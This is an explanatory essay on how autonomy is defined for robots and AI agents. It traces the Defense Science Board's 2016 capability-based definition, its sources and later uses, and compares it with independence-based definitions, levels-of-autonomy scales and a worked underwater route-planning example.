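# Defining autonomy for robots and AI agents: the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition and its rivals

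## Automation, remote control and the two meanings of autonomy

Definitions of autonomy in robotics and artificial intelligence agree that an autonomous machine carries out a task without a person steering every step, but they differ on what to emphasize. Some define autonomy by what the machine can do, such as perceive its surroundings, form a plan and choose between plans, while others define it by how far the machine runs without anyone intervening. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, defined autonomy by ability in its Summer Study on Autonomy. It wrote that an autonomous system must be able to compose and select among courses of action, meaning sequences of steps toward a goal.

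Ability and independence often go together, since a machine that plans well is easier to leave alone, but a machine can have one without the other. Suppose a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft has software that can plan a route around a storm, notice that fuel is running short and pick another airfield, but its crew nearly always leaves the software switched off and flies by hand. The aircraft has more ability than a thermostat but less independence, because a thermostat can run for six years without anyone touching it, even though all it does is compare the room's temperature with a number and turn the air conditioner on or off.

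The aircraft is clearly more autonomous if autonomy means being able to make and choose plans, because the thermostat can't plan at all, but the thermostat is clearly more autonomous if autonomy means running without people. Two engineers using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about both machines and still disagree about which is more autonomous.

The aircraft is invented, but crews do find some software awkward to use. Shively's *Human Autonomy Integration*, a set of NASA slides from 2015, listed the faults of the control stations crews then used to fly unmanned aircraft, including an autopilot that could take 22 keystrokes to turn on. Even good software may go unused if it is that hard to turn on.

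The thermostat comes from the research literature, where it is something of a standard puzzle. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, worked it through with a simple measure. Take every path the room's temperature could follow under the thermostat's control, from any starting temperature, within a time limit of 20 minutes. They call this set the machine's behaviour potential (BP). Some of those paths reach the goal, and these make up its success potential (SP). The ratio between the sizes of the two sets is the machine's "fulfillment":

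$$\text{Fulfillment} = \frac{|SP|}{|BP|}$$

If the goal is only to keep the room at or below the chosen temperature, and the air conditioner is strong enough, every path succeeds and the ratio is 1. The thermostat never needs help, but its behaviour potential is tiny because it can do only two things. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that it is autonomous in the sense of needing no human input, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours. The perfect score also depends heavily on the goal being easy. If the same device, with no heater attached, had to keep the room warm in January, its fulfillment would fall sharply.

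### Unmanned, remote and automated

Autonomy is easy to confuse with several related terms, including "unmanned". An unmanned system is a machine with no person aboard, whether a person or the machine makes the decisions. A Defense Science Board briefing abbreviates the term to UxS, where the x stands for the domain, such as air or ground.

Under remote operation, also called teleoperation, a person at a distance makes the decisions. The operator (the person who directs or supervises a system while it runs) sends commands, and the machine's motors carry them out. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that the US military had widely adopted robots and unmanned vehicles over the previous ten years, and that the vast majority were "remotely operated rather than autonomous".

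Supervisory control lies between steering a machine and leaving it alone. Suppose an operator on a ship wants a robot arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt. She could guide every movement by joystick, or she could store a short program that makes the arm grip the nut, rotate it half a turn and pull. If the arm meets resistance, the nut is still on the thread and the arm repeats the steps. If it doesn't, the arm stops and hands back control. She starts the program with a button and watches, ready to take the joystick if something slips. The arm makes small decisions for a minute or two, within conditions she has chosen, while she plans, programs, monitors and occasionally steps in.

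This changes the operator's job as well as the machine's. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs in which people had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

"Automation" has a broad and a narrow sense. Sheridan, in *Automation*, used the broad sense, which covers any work that a machine or computer does for people faster, more accurately or more economically than they would do it themselves. The thermostat, the nut-removing program and the aircraft's route planner all qualify, and autonomy is then a special kind of automation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), also treats autonomy as a kind of automation, distinguished by active decision-making during operation. Classical automation can cope with variation too,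 but its designers foresee the variation and often change the surroundings to limit it. A welding robot uses feedback to correct its movements from moment to moment, but engineers have arranged the factory around it so that it seldom meets anything new.

In the narrow sense, a system cannot be both automated and autonomous. The 2016 summer study counted a system as automated, and not autonomous, if it runs under prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. Other authors require less for autonomy. Goodrich and colleagues illustrate one common distinction with a toaster. A toaster that heats every slice for the same number of seconds is automated, while one that senses how brown the toast is and stops at the right shade responds to its environment, which some writers count as autonomy. But the sensing toaster still follows a fixed rule ("stop when brown"), so it would seem to remain automated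 under the Defense Science Board's wording. The meaning of "automated, not autonomous" therefore depends on which distinction the writer is using.

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools might be a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system. "Unmanned" doesn't suit a program well, but the other distinctions apply reasonably well. The person in charge, whom most writers on agents call the user, can dictate each step, supervise a longer stretch of work, or assign the goal and leave the agent to work unsupervised. The label "agent" doesn't specify which of these arrangements is in use, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, says that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

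### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

A person is in the loop when the machine proposes an action and cannot complete the cycle without them. A person is on the loop when the machine completes the cycle alone while someone watches and can stop or redirect it. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. An AI agent that drafts an email and holds it until the user clicks "send" has its user in the loop. If it sends the email after a minute unless the user objects, the user is on the loop. If it sends the email while the user is asleep, the user is out of the loop, even if the settings page has a cancel button, because the user is not awake to press it.

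The last case shows a weakness in the vocabulary. To be on the loop, a person needs formal permission to intervene and must also be able to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. That ability depends on the speed of the system and the state of the person as much as on the design.

Aviation researchers use "out of the loop" in a related but different sense, to describe an operator whose grasp of the situation has weakened after a long spell of monitoring. Such an operator may hold full authority and still react late. Shively lists this problem, along with brittleness when something unplanned happens, among the drawbacks of automating as much as possible and leaving people the remainder. He also reports a NASA experiment on how quickly pilots of unmanned aircraft obeyed instructions from air traffic control. Pilots used one of three interfaces: a system that accepted only waypoints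 (points on the map for the aircraft to fly to), an autopilot with quick inputs, or stick and throttle. With waypoints alone, they did markedly worse on every measured component of their response and complied significantly more slowly than with the autopilot or manual control. Since the autopilot did not share this handicap, the problem seems to have been the difficulty of giving the aircraft a new order, rather than automation as such, which means that a person's ability to intervene depends partly on the design of the controls.

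### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Three positions around a loop make a coarse scale. A finer one had existed since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. Their scale has ten levels, running from a person who does nearly everything to a computer that answers to nobody. Four of them give the idea:

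| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | carries out the operation once the person hands it over | does the whole job up to that point |
| 5 | chooses an action | must approve before the computer acts |
| 6 | chooses an action and gives notice of it | has time to stop it |
| 10 | decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to report it | may never hear of it |

At level 5 the person is in the loop, and at level 6 the person is on the loop. The difference is that if the person says nothing, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job in every case, and the levels differ mainly in whether it has to tell anyone.

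Later authors have printed the scale in several versions, so a level number can mislead if the version isn't given. Shively's slides reduce it to eight levels, the last being "computer does everything autonomously". The version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, starts with a computer that offers no assistance, whereas the computer at Sheridan and Verplank's first level at least carries out the operation. Controllers and pilots had argued for years over whether operators should stay in the loop or become supervisors. The SKYbrary article uses the scale to argue that this is not a yes-or-no choice, since one can ask which level suits which job.

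The scale ranks machines by who decides and who may intervene, not by how clever they are. Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels presuppose some capability and specify a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, ending or interrupting what the machine does. A thermostat that switches the air conditioner on and off without needing approval or reporting its actions belongs near the top. The surveillance aircraft belongs near the bottom when flown by hand, but it moves up several levels as soon as its crew engages the route planner and stops flying by hand, even though its software hasn't changed.

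Scales of this kind are now common for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest, the user is an "operator" who does the high-level planning and calls on the agent for particular subtasks. At the fourth, the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. At the fifth, the user is an "observer" who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. As in the 1978 scale, the levels are ranked by how control is divided. Critics of such levels, including the Defense Science Board, think they direct designers' attention to the wrong thing.

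### The two definitions, and what depends on them

A machine is autonomous under a capability definition to the extent that it can do certain things, such as form plans and choose among them, and under an independence definition to the extent that it operates without human intervention.

Published definitions often mix the two meanings. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study of robots in the workplace, defines autonomy as independence, meaning the extent to which a robot "can carry out its own operations and processes without external control". The study contrasts a fully teleoperated robot, which needs a person throughout the task, with a delivery robot that takes orders at intervals and works unsupervised in between. But the word "can" makes the definition partly about capability, because a robot that could operate without control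 may still be under it. Gammelli and colleagues combine the two meanings openly, defining autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives "without direct external guidance". This works well for a self-driving car that both plans its route and drives unaided. It is unclear whether the definition covers the surveillance aircraft, which has the capacity but few chances to use it.

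The choice of definition matters most when spending or legal decisions depend on it. An army that wants to buy more autonomy should buy better sensors and planning software under a capability definition, and could keep its whole crew, but under an independence definition it could meet its target by removing people from the machines it already has. Air & Space Forces Magazine leaned toward independence when it described the Predator and Reaper drones as an intermediate step toward fully autonomous systems and expected the next steps to reduce the crew's interventions.

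The two meanings of autonomy also call for different tests. To test capability, engineers have to put the machine in situations that require a choice, including some that nobody scripted, and judge what it chooses. To test independence, they can count how often someone has to step in and how long the machine runs in between. A thermostat would easily pass the second test. The 2016 summer study called for new methods of testing and evaluation, and for people to be able to tell whether a system already in use was still working within its competence. Hours without an intervention are poor evidence of that, since the operator may have missed the errors.

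In medicine, a single autonomy label can hide who is responsible for a patient. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, therefore recommends reporting several things separately, including what the robot can sense, plan or execute, what the AI can recommend, and how far the work proceeds without continuous input. It also recommends reporting who approves high-risk actions, who overrides the system and who remains accountable. Two surgical robots with identical skills could then get different entries if a surgeon must approve each cut in one hospital but only watches in the other.

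The choice of definition matters most in a legal ban, such as a treaty that prohibits "autonomous weapons" without defining the term. A simple land mine explodes under whoever steps on it, with no operator involved, so it would be banned under an independence definition but allowed under a capability definition, because it forms no plans. A drone that can find targets, compare ways of attacking them and pick the best, but cannot fire until an officer agrees, would be banned under the capability definition. It would be allowed under the independence definition only while the approval requirement is switched on.

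## What the Defense Science Board wrote in 2016, and where the wording came from

The Defense Science Board is an advisory committee and cannot make policy. It noted at the front of its 2016 summer study that the conclusions might not be the official position of the Department of Defense. The study's definition of autonomy therefore began as advice to the armed forces, although the Department later adopted most of the wording.

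The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics ordered the study in November 2014 to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems limiting wider military use of autonomy. Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, whom the Council on Foreign Relations identifies as a retired major general, chaired the work. The Defense Science Board stopped gathering information in August 2015 and dated the final report June 2016. The news service Inside Defense reports that it was released to the public on 1 August 2016, so the evidence was about a year old by then.

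The Board began by defining autonomy for the purposes of its study, because the word had "many definitions and interpretations". It was not proposing a definition for every engineer or lawyer, though many people who have since quoted the definition leave out that limit.

### The passage "About autonomy"

The definition is a three-sentence paragraph in the introduction. In the first sentence, the Board wrote that autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within specific boundaries. For example, a convoy commander might let a truck's software choose the road, provided that the truck avoids a weak bridge and arrives before dawn. However well the software plans, it may choose the road only because the commander delegated that choice, and only within those limits. The word "entity" is broad enough to cover people as well as machines.

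If delegation were the only requirement, very simple machines would count as autonomous. A householder delegates to a thermostat the decision of when to run the air conditioner, within the limit of a chosen temperature. The definition then distinguishes autonomy from automation, which excludes the thermostat because it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation.

The contrast is hard to apply to software because every program follows its code. A route planner may compare thousands of routes, but it compares them by the same procedure each time. If that procedure counted as a prescriptive rule, no computer could be autonomous, and the Board plainly thought that computers could have autonomous capabilities. The sentence makes better sense if the rules are instructions about the task. The instruction "If there is a storm ahead, turn back" fixes what an aircraft does, while "Reach an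 airfield with fuel to spare" leaves the software to work out what to do. Even on this reading the line is blurry, because a patient engineer could write separate instructions for nearly every storm, and the Board did not say how much latitude is enough.

In the sentence that people quote, the Board wrote that to be autonomous, a system "must" be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach goals, based on its "knowledge and understanding of the world, itself, and the situation". The word "must" makes this capability necessary for autonomy, but nothing in the sentence makes it sufficient.

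Together with the opening sentence, this suggests that autonomy requires both a machine that can plan and a person with authority who lets it do so. The surveillance aircraft whose crew leaves the route planner switched off would have the necessary capability, but nobody would have delegated a decision to it. The Board's best-known sentence, the one about capability, would make the aircraft seem autonomous if read alone, so the Board's full position relies less purely on capability than that sentence does.

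Readers could also misread "independently," which describes how the system composes and selects plans, not whether it may carry them out without permission. A drone that cannot fire until an officer agrees can still compose and select its plan on its own.

The Board then qualified the definition in a separate paragraph, writing that "no machine—and no person—is truly autonomous in the strict sense" and that it would therefore sometimes speak of "autonomous capabilities" rather than "autonomous systems". A footnote there cites "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'", a 2013 article by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods.

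Naval minehunting shows why it is useful to describe capabilities, rather than whole vehicles, as autonomous. At the time of the study, the Navy used an autonomous underwater vehicle to search for mines and a separate vehicle, steered remotely from a crewed ship, to dispose of them. If a single vehicle searched autonomously but was steered remotely during disposal, it would be odd to call the whole vehicle either autonomous or not autonomous, but one could say that it had an autonomous capability for searching and none for disposal.

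The Board, however, placed autonomous function at the level of the system, not the component. A sonar that picks out a mine-like shape would be a component, while the vehicle that uses the sonar's output to decide where to search next could have an autonomous function. The Board also kept using the term "autonomous systems" through much of the report, including in the title of the chapter on trust.

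### Shattuck's slides and the IHMC wording

The Board took the capability sentence from slides by Lawrence Shattuck, "Transitioning to Autonomy: A human systems integration perspective", which it cited in a footnote. Shattuck presented them at a NASA workshop on the changing role of people in air transport in March 2015, about four months after the Under Secretary had ordered the study. He labelled the text "IHMC Definitions", after the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. At the same workshop, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (2015) presented the Board's own earlier report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), but the Board cited Shattuck for its 2016 definition.

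The slides define autonomy as an ability of an "intelligent system", which also specifies what sort of thing can have it. When the Board borrowed this wording, it turned the ability into a condition that any system must meet to be autonomous, and put the sentence about delegation before it. A machine can have more or less of an ability, but a condition suggests a yes-or-no answer. That may be one reason the Board had to add almost immediately that nothing is autonomous in the strict sense of the word.

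The slides also define robotics and automation, but those definitions have a different history. Their wording closely matches a statement by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a professional body for engineers. Goldberg (2012) quoted the statement in *What is Automation?*, an editorial meant to help researchers choose between the society's two journals for their next paper. According to the society, robotics research emphasizes the intelligence and adaptability that a machine needs in unstructured environments, while automation research emphasizes efficiency and reliability and deals with systems that "operate autonomously, often in structured environments over extended periods".

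The society was using "autonomously" in the independence sense. A bottling plant that runs all night with nobody at the controls, a standard piece of automation, operates autonomously in that sense. On Shattuck's slides, automated systems operate "without direct control" instead. Whoever changed the wording probably noticed that keeping "autonomously" would have described automated systems as operating autonomously, beside a definition of autonomy that most of them could not meet.

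The earlier wording separates two meanings of autonomy that ordinary usage combines. It treats working without direct control as a mark of automation, and the ability to compose and choose plans as the mark of autonomy. By this test, a thermostat that nobody has touched for six years is automated but not autonomous. The Board kept the two categories separate but distinguished them by whether a system follows prescriptive rules, so its 2016 report doesn't show that independence from control had been a mark of automation.

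The match with the society's statement also weakens the evidence about who wrote the autonomy sentence. Some of the text under the "IHMC Definitions" label had been published elsewhere by January 2012, more than three years before the workshop, so the label evidently covers some borrowed text. The institute is still the most likely source of the autonomy wording, given the label, but no author is named there.

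### At rest and in motion

The Board distinguished autonomy "at rest", which operates in software, from autonomy "in motion", which has a physical presence. The first includes planning programs and expert advisers, and the second includes robots and self-driving vehicles. The report's business example is Amazon, whose recommendation engine is at rest, while its packing line and the warehouse robots it acquired with Kiva Systems in 2012 are in motion. Systems at rest can still act quickly and do harm. One that the Board imagined would control a rapid exchange of cyber weapons and defences, entirely in software. An AI agent that books flights would also be at rest, even though people travel on the flights it books.

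Including software made the study much broader than one about unmanned vehicles. However, some of the Board's examples do not clearly fit its definition. It listed fraud-detection tools that monitored more than 1,200 card transactions a second and identified fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. Such a tool classifies payments but does not obviously compose a course of action. The Board also called Amazon's packing line "fully autonomous", but if the line wraps every book according to fixed instructions, it might count as automated under the Board's own distinction between automated and autonomous systems.

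IBM's Watson for Oncology comes closer to meeting the definition. The Board reported that Watson had taken in over 12 million pages of medical material and could recommend courses of treatment within 30 seconds. A course of treatment is a course of action, though the oncologist made the final selection. The Board introduced this group of examples as "autonomous sensing and decision-support techniques", so it may have meant them as components of autonomy rather than complete examples of it. Either way, the Board used the word "autonomous" more loosely than its own definition allows.

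The Board also sorted the underlying technologies into four groups, Sense, Think/Decide, Act and Team, and estimated how soon the technologies in each would be available. In a minehunting vehicle, sonar would belong to Sense and the propulsion motors to Act. Software that judges whether a shape is a mine and chooses where to look next would belong to Think/Decide. Team would cover technology for sharing work with the ship's crew and other vehicles.

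The groups had developed for different reasons. Many industries wanted smaller, lighter sensors that used less power, whether or not they were meant for robots. Think/Decide had gained from faster computers and very large datasets. Factories seeking higher productivity had paid for much of the early work on machines that move and handle objects. Team had become more important as more applications required people and machines to work together.

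The capability sentence includes only part of this. To meet its condition, a system needs some form of Sense to know the situation, even if its "sensor" is only a data feed, and Think/Decide to compose and select plans. It doesn't need to be able to move anything or cooperate with anyone. The Board evidently thought a useful military system needed more than the condition requires.

### A definition for a report about speed

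The Board's main message was that the Pentagon had to adopt autonomy faster. *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy* (Selinger, 2016), a report for the trade publication Defense Daily, led with that advice. The co-chairs thought autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though they conceded this was difficult to quantify. Commercial demand was improving the technology faster than military programmes were, and rivals could buy the results too. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, similarly wrote in a cover letter quoted by Inside Defense that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate".

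The definition suited this argument. It covered software, so the Board could cite online retailers and card companies as evidence that autonomy already worked. It also required planning, which meant that the Pentagon's large fleet of remotely operated aircraft and robots did not count as progress. A definition based on the absence of a crew would have made the armed forces look far more advanced, though nothing suggests that the Board chose its wording for these reasons.

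The introduction asks the reader to imagine a list of things, and in several of them a machine makes a choice. Unlike simple land mines, which cannot tell soldiers from farmers, smart mines would distinguish warships from fishing boats. Computers looking for signs of weapons proliferation would choose which databases to search as well as searching them.

Yet the co-chairs wanted autonomy partly because they wanted independence. They hoped it would ease operational problems including dangerous missions, long endurance and intermittent communications. Remote operation already keeps a crew out of danger. But when the radio link drops, the vehicle has to carry on alone, and if conditions change it also needs some ability to plan. Autonomy is valuable in that situation largely because the operator cannot be reached.

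Because budgets were tight, the co-chairs proposed no major new programmes. They instead recommended ten demonstration projects, including underwater vehicles to clear sea mines and software to plan supplies, and a set of harder "stretch problems" such as cheap autonomous swarms. They considered their recommendations on how the whole Department should design, test and buy autonomous systems far more important and more urgent than any single programme.

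Many of those recommendations concerned trust, which the Board called "core" to wider adoption. Designers had to make a system trustworthy for its missions, and people had to be able to check that it stayed within its "envelope of competence" in use. The definition helps explain this emphasis. Testers can go through a short list of fixed instructions, but a machine that composes its own plans may produce one that nobody examined in advance, so someone has to judge its conduct after testing.

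The Federation of American Scientists, in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, complained that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. The Federation acknowledged that the Board wanted people to be able to detect when a system was working outside its competence and respond. The complaint is still partly justified, because detection helps only if there is time to respond, and the Board recommended autonomy partly for operations in which people can't make decisions quickly enough.

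### Later uses of the sentence

C4ISRNET (2016), a defence news outlet, reprinted most of the passage in August 2016, including the sentence on delegation. Nobody was obliged to use the Board's definition, and a year later CNA (2017), a US defence research organization, still listed the lack of a universally agreed conceptual framework for autonomy as one of four key gaps facing the Pentagon.

The Department of Defense then put a version of the definition into its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042*, which gives strategic guidance to all the armed services. USNI News, which posted the document as *Pentagon Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap 2017-2042* (2018), says it was issued on 28 August 2018. The roadmap was meant to guide budget planners as well as engineers. The Department had requested about $4.2 billion for unmanned systems for fiscal year 2017.

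The Department's roadmap defines autonomy as the ability of an "entity" to "independently develop and select among different courses of ...", and cites the Board in a footnote. Replacing the Board's "compose" with "develop" changes little. More significantly, the Department dropped the Board's sentence about delegation, so a capability that the Board had treated as a requirement for autonomy became the whole definition.

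The Department also completed the contrast with automation by writing that autonomous systems have rules too, but broad ones that let them depart from a baseline. This supports the reading that the Board was objecting to narrow instructions, not to computer code as such. In the same paragraph, though, the Department moved back toward treating autonomy as a scale of human control. It described a "broad spectrum of autonomy" that begins with remote-controlled and automated systems, which its own definition had just excluded.

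Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner also used the sentence in their 2022 robotics paper, *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*. They took it from an earlier work by Tessier, who had quoted the Board, and named Shattuck as the original source. Their version also defines autonomy as the capability itself. They set aside the view of autonomy as a power relationship between people and robots because their subject was the internal design that lets a robot reason and act. They also quoted a much broader definition by Franklin and Graesser, in which an autonomous agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and pointed out that this definition covers a thermostat.

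Other writers for the same military readership defined autonomy as independence. A team writing for DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, collected definitions and mission statements from several organizations, looked for elements whose removal would change the meaning, and kept those that best matched all the parties. The resulting definition, in DSIAC's *Systems Engineering of Autonomy*, requires only that an entity be able to perceive its surroundings and act in them "with some level of independence". The team even allowed for autonomous systems built from automated functions. Looking for common ground tends to favour undemanding wording, and "some level of independence" excludes very little.

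The vocabulary was still unsettled in late 2025. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) complained that vendors used "autonomous" for anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system. They urged the Pentagon to set shared definitions but did not mention the Board's definition. Both are executives at companies that sell autonomous technology to the military, and they acknowledged a commercial interest. This gives them a reason to want common standards, though their complaint about marketing criticizes their own industry.

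For weapons, the most commonly cited definition uses a different test, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). It comes from a Pentagon directive and depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that philosophers and lawyers understand autonomy differently from engineers, and argues that anyone using the term should define it explicitly. Its refined definition of an autonomous weapon leaves the degree of autonomy as a variable, "level n".

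On a page that was online in June 2026, BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, defined "mission autonomy" as the ability of an autonomous system to formulate courses of action independently and then choose among them. The definition closely follows the Board's 2016 wording, except that it replaces knowledge of "itself" with knowledge of the system's "own capabilities and limitations". The Board made the ability to compose and choose plans a condition for calling a system autonomous. BAE Systems applies the description to systems it already calls autonomous, so its definition doesn't help readers decide which systems are autonomous.

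## Composing and selecting courses of action

Under the 2016 summer study's definition, an autonomous system must be able to both compose and select courses of action. A machine composes a course of action when it arranges steps into a sequence that nobody gave it. A hospital delivery robot that chooses among six stored routes to the pharmacy by the time of day is selecting but not composing, because a technician composed the routes.

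Some machines neither compose nor select courses of action. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, described an automated system as one that follows a script. The script may be sophisticated, but the designers have already made every choice in it, and if something unplanned happens, the system stops and waits for human help. In Frost's account, an autonomous system makes its own choices and keeps trying to reach its objectives when something unexpected happens.

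### A vehicle with a blocked route

A constructed example shows how following a script, selecting a stored plan and composing a new one differ. An underwater vehicle carries 8 units of energy and has to travel from A to D. Two other waypoints, B and C, lie between them, and each leg costs the same in both directions:

| Leg | Energy |
|---|---|
| A–B | 2 |
| B–D | 3 |
| B–C | 1 |
| A–C | 4 |
| C–D | 3 |

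Engineers have stored two complete routes, A–B–D, which uses 5 units, and A–C–D, which uses 7. The vehicle sets off on the route that uses less, reaches B with 6 units left and finds a fishing net across the leg from B to D.

If the vehicle follows a script, its next instruction is to go to D, which it can't do, so it stops at B.

If the vehicle can select among stored routes, it still has A–C–D, but that route starts at A. Going back to A takes 2 units of energy and A–C–D takes 7. With the 2 units already used, the trip would take 11, which is 3 more than the vehicle carried. A selector that checks its energy will stay at B. Without that check, the vehicle will return to A and use up its 8 units by the time it reaches C, which is only 1 unit from B.

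If the vehicle has a planner, it uses the map instead of the list of routes. It composes the route B–C–D, which takes 4 units from its current position, and has used 6 units in total when it reaches D.

The ability to replan also changes which first move is sensible. Suppose only the leg from B to D is in doubt. The planner can safely head for B, because the trip will take 5 units if the leg is open and 6 if it is blocked, both less than the 7 units for A–C–D. The selector would be stranded at B if the leg were blocked, so if a blockage is at all likely, it should go by way of C from the start.

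The example slightly understates what a selector can do. If its engineers had also stored A–B–C–D and let the vehicle join a stored route partway along, the vehicle would also have arrived for 6 units. Storing every route would be easy on this map, because only four lead from A to D without visiting a waypoint twice. But with ten waypoints between A and D, and a leg between every pair of points, there are 9,864,101 such routes. Composing plans matters in practice largely because nobody can write out a list that long, or foresee which routes a blockage will rule out.

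### How a planner finds a route

A planner needs a description of the problem and a way to search it. The description includes states and actions. A state records everything the planner has to keep track of, here the vehicle's location, its remaining energy and the legs it knows to be blocked. The Defense Science Board made that kind of knowledge a separate part of its definition. An action has conditions and effects, and takes the vehicle from one state to another. To cross from B to C, the vehicle must be at B with at least 1 unit of energy, and the leg must be open. Afterwards the vehicle is at C with 1 unit less.

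A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that leads from the current state to the goal, with the conditions for each action satisfied when its turn comes. If $c(a_i)$ is the energy that action $a_i$ uses and $E$ is the energy left, the planner looks for the plan that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i) \le E$$

A common search method is to keep a list of partial routes and always extend the one with the lowest total. At the start, the list contains A–B at 2 and A–C at 4. The planner extends A–B and gets A–B–C at 3 and A–B–D at 5. It can now drop A–C, because A–B–C reaches C for 3 units instead of 4. It extends A–B–C next and gets A–B–C–D at 6. The remaining route with the lowest total is A–B–D at 5, which already ends at D, so the search is over.

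When the vehicle meets the net, the planner removes the leg B–D from the map and searches again from B, with 6 units of energy. The list now begins with B–C, which uses 1 unit, and B–A, which uses 2. Extending B–C gives B–C–D, which uses 4. Extending B–A gives B–A–C, which uses 6, and the planner drops it because it can already reach C using 1. Of the remaining routes, B–C–D uses the least energy, so the vehicle takes it. This replanning is the same search from a new starting point, and the program needs no specific rule for going through C when B–D is blocked.

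*Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) describes an underwater vehicle that has to find a pipeline, then follow and inspect it. The paper represents each task as an action in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and distinguishes surprises that require a new sequence of tasks from those that don't. If a thruster fails, the vehicle reconfigures itself and continues the same task. If the water turns murky, it searches from a lower altitude. Only a critically low battery makes it interrupt the task and recharge. An engineer could write the recharging response as a single fixed rule, though, so a vehicle that stops to recharge hasn't necessarily planned anything.

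The planning problem can change once a mission is underway. *PRO-SPECT* (2026), which concerns teams of one aerial and one ground vehicle, initially plans for the two to start together with a full battery. When the team replans during the mission, the vehicles may be apart and the aircraft may have used some of its flight time. The planner then subtracts that time from the energy budget and solves part of the original problem again. It also adjusts how much risk the next stretch may carry, so that repeated replanning doesn't push the total risk above the limit for the whole mission.

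Some robots replan constantly, such as the quadrotor drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example. Its planner produces a new trajectory about ten times a second, and its flight controller adjusts the drone's motion about 200 times a second to follow that trajectory. The controller corrects errors by feedback, much as a welding robot does, and does not compose courses of action, so even a drone that plans very well contains a good deal of automation.

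Selecting a plan is a separate problem from composing one. Two planners could compose the same options and select different ones because their designers had them minimize different things. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (2024) describes an underwater vehicle with five possible paths. A typical planner picks the shortest, but another is arguably the safest, with a decent average travel time and very little variation. The paper's method finds such paths by running each candidate through a realistic simulation and assessing its risk.

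Different components can also compose a plan and check it. In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), a language model replanned for a vehicle on a lake after a rudder fault. The vehicle could no longer turn with a radius much under 10 metres. The model proposed a radius of 12 metres and half the original speed, and a conventional solver confirmed that the new path stayed clear of the shore and within the vehicle's limits.

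### Rules about actions and rules for finding them

The planner in the example always followed its search procedure, so it is autonomous only if the Defense Science Board's "prescriptive rules" are rules that specify actions, such as "from B, go to D", and not rules for finding actions, such as "extend the shortest route". The Board's chapter on trust supports this reading, because there the Board expected significant autonomy to come from machines that infer what a commander intends and act "in a non-pre-programmed fashion" in situations that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw. A search procedure can act this way even though somebody programmed it.

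A program can therefore be autonomous. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) generalizes the point by proposing that behaviour is autonomous when it can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons. The vehicle turned toward C because of what happened in its circuits, but also because the direct leg was blocked and C offered the best way around. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only chemical and biological explanations, so neither is autonomous. On this view, the vehicle's reasons still explain its turn even after we discover the algorithm that produced it.

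A sceptic could explain the thermostat's behaviour by reasons too, claiming that it started the air conditioner because the room was hot and cooling would help. The paper requires that one can "reasonably" explain the behaviour as the outcome of deliberation, so much depends on what counts as reasonable. The best reply is probably that a thermostat never has two ways of cooling the room to choose between. But that reply relies on the requirement to compose and select, so the idea of two explanations doesn't give an independent way to exclude the thermostat.

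Philosophers often set a higher standard. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they reserve autonomy in the strict sense for beings that can prescribe the rules governing their own actions, and contrast them with automata, which follow movements programmed from outside. The underwater planner would not meet this standard because it wrote neither its search rule nor its goal. The Board did not require a machine to choose its own goals. The same paper accepts that learning algorithms are more autonomous than automatons such as coffee machines.

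The Board's distinction between autonomous and automated systems is harder to apply when a stored list replaces the planner. Suppose the engineers run the planner in advance for every combination of place, remaining energy and blocked legs, and store the answers. One entry would be "at B, with 6 units left and B–D blocked, go to C". The vehicle then carries only the list. Each entry is a rule that prescribes an action and permits no deviation, so the Board's wording, taken literally, makes this vehicle automated and the planning vehicle autonomous, even though the two behave identically on this map.

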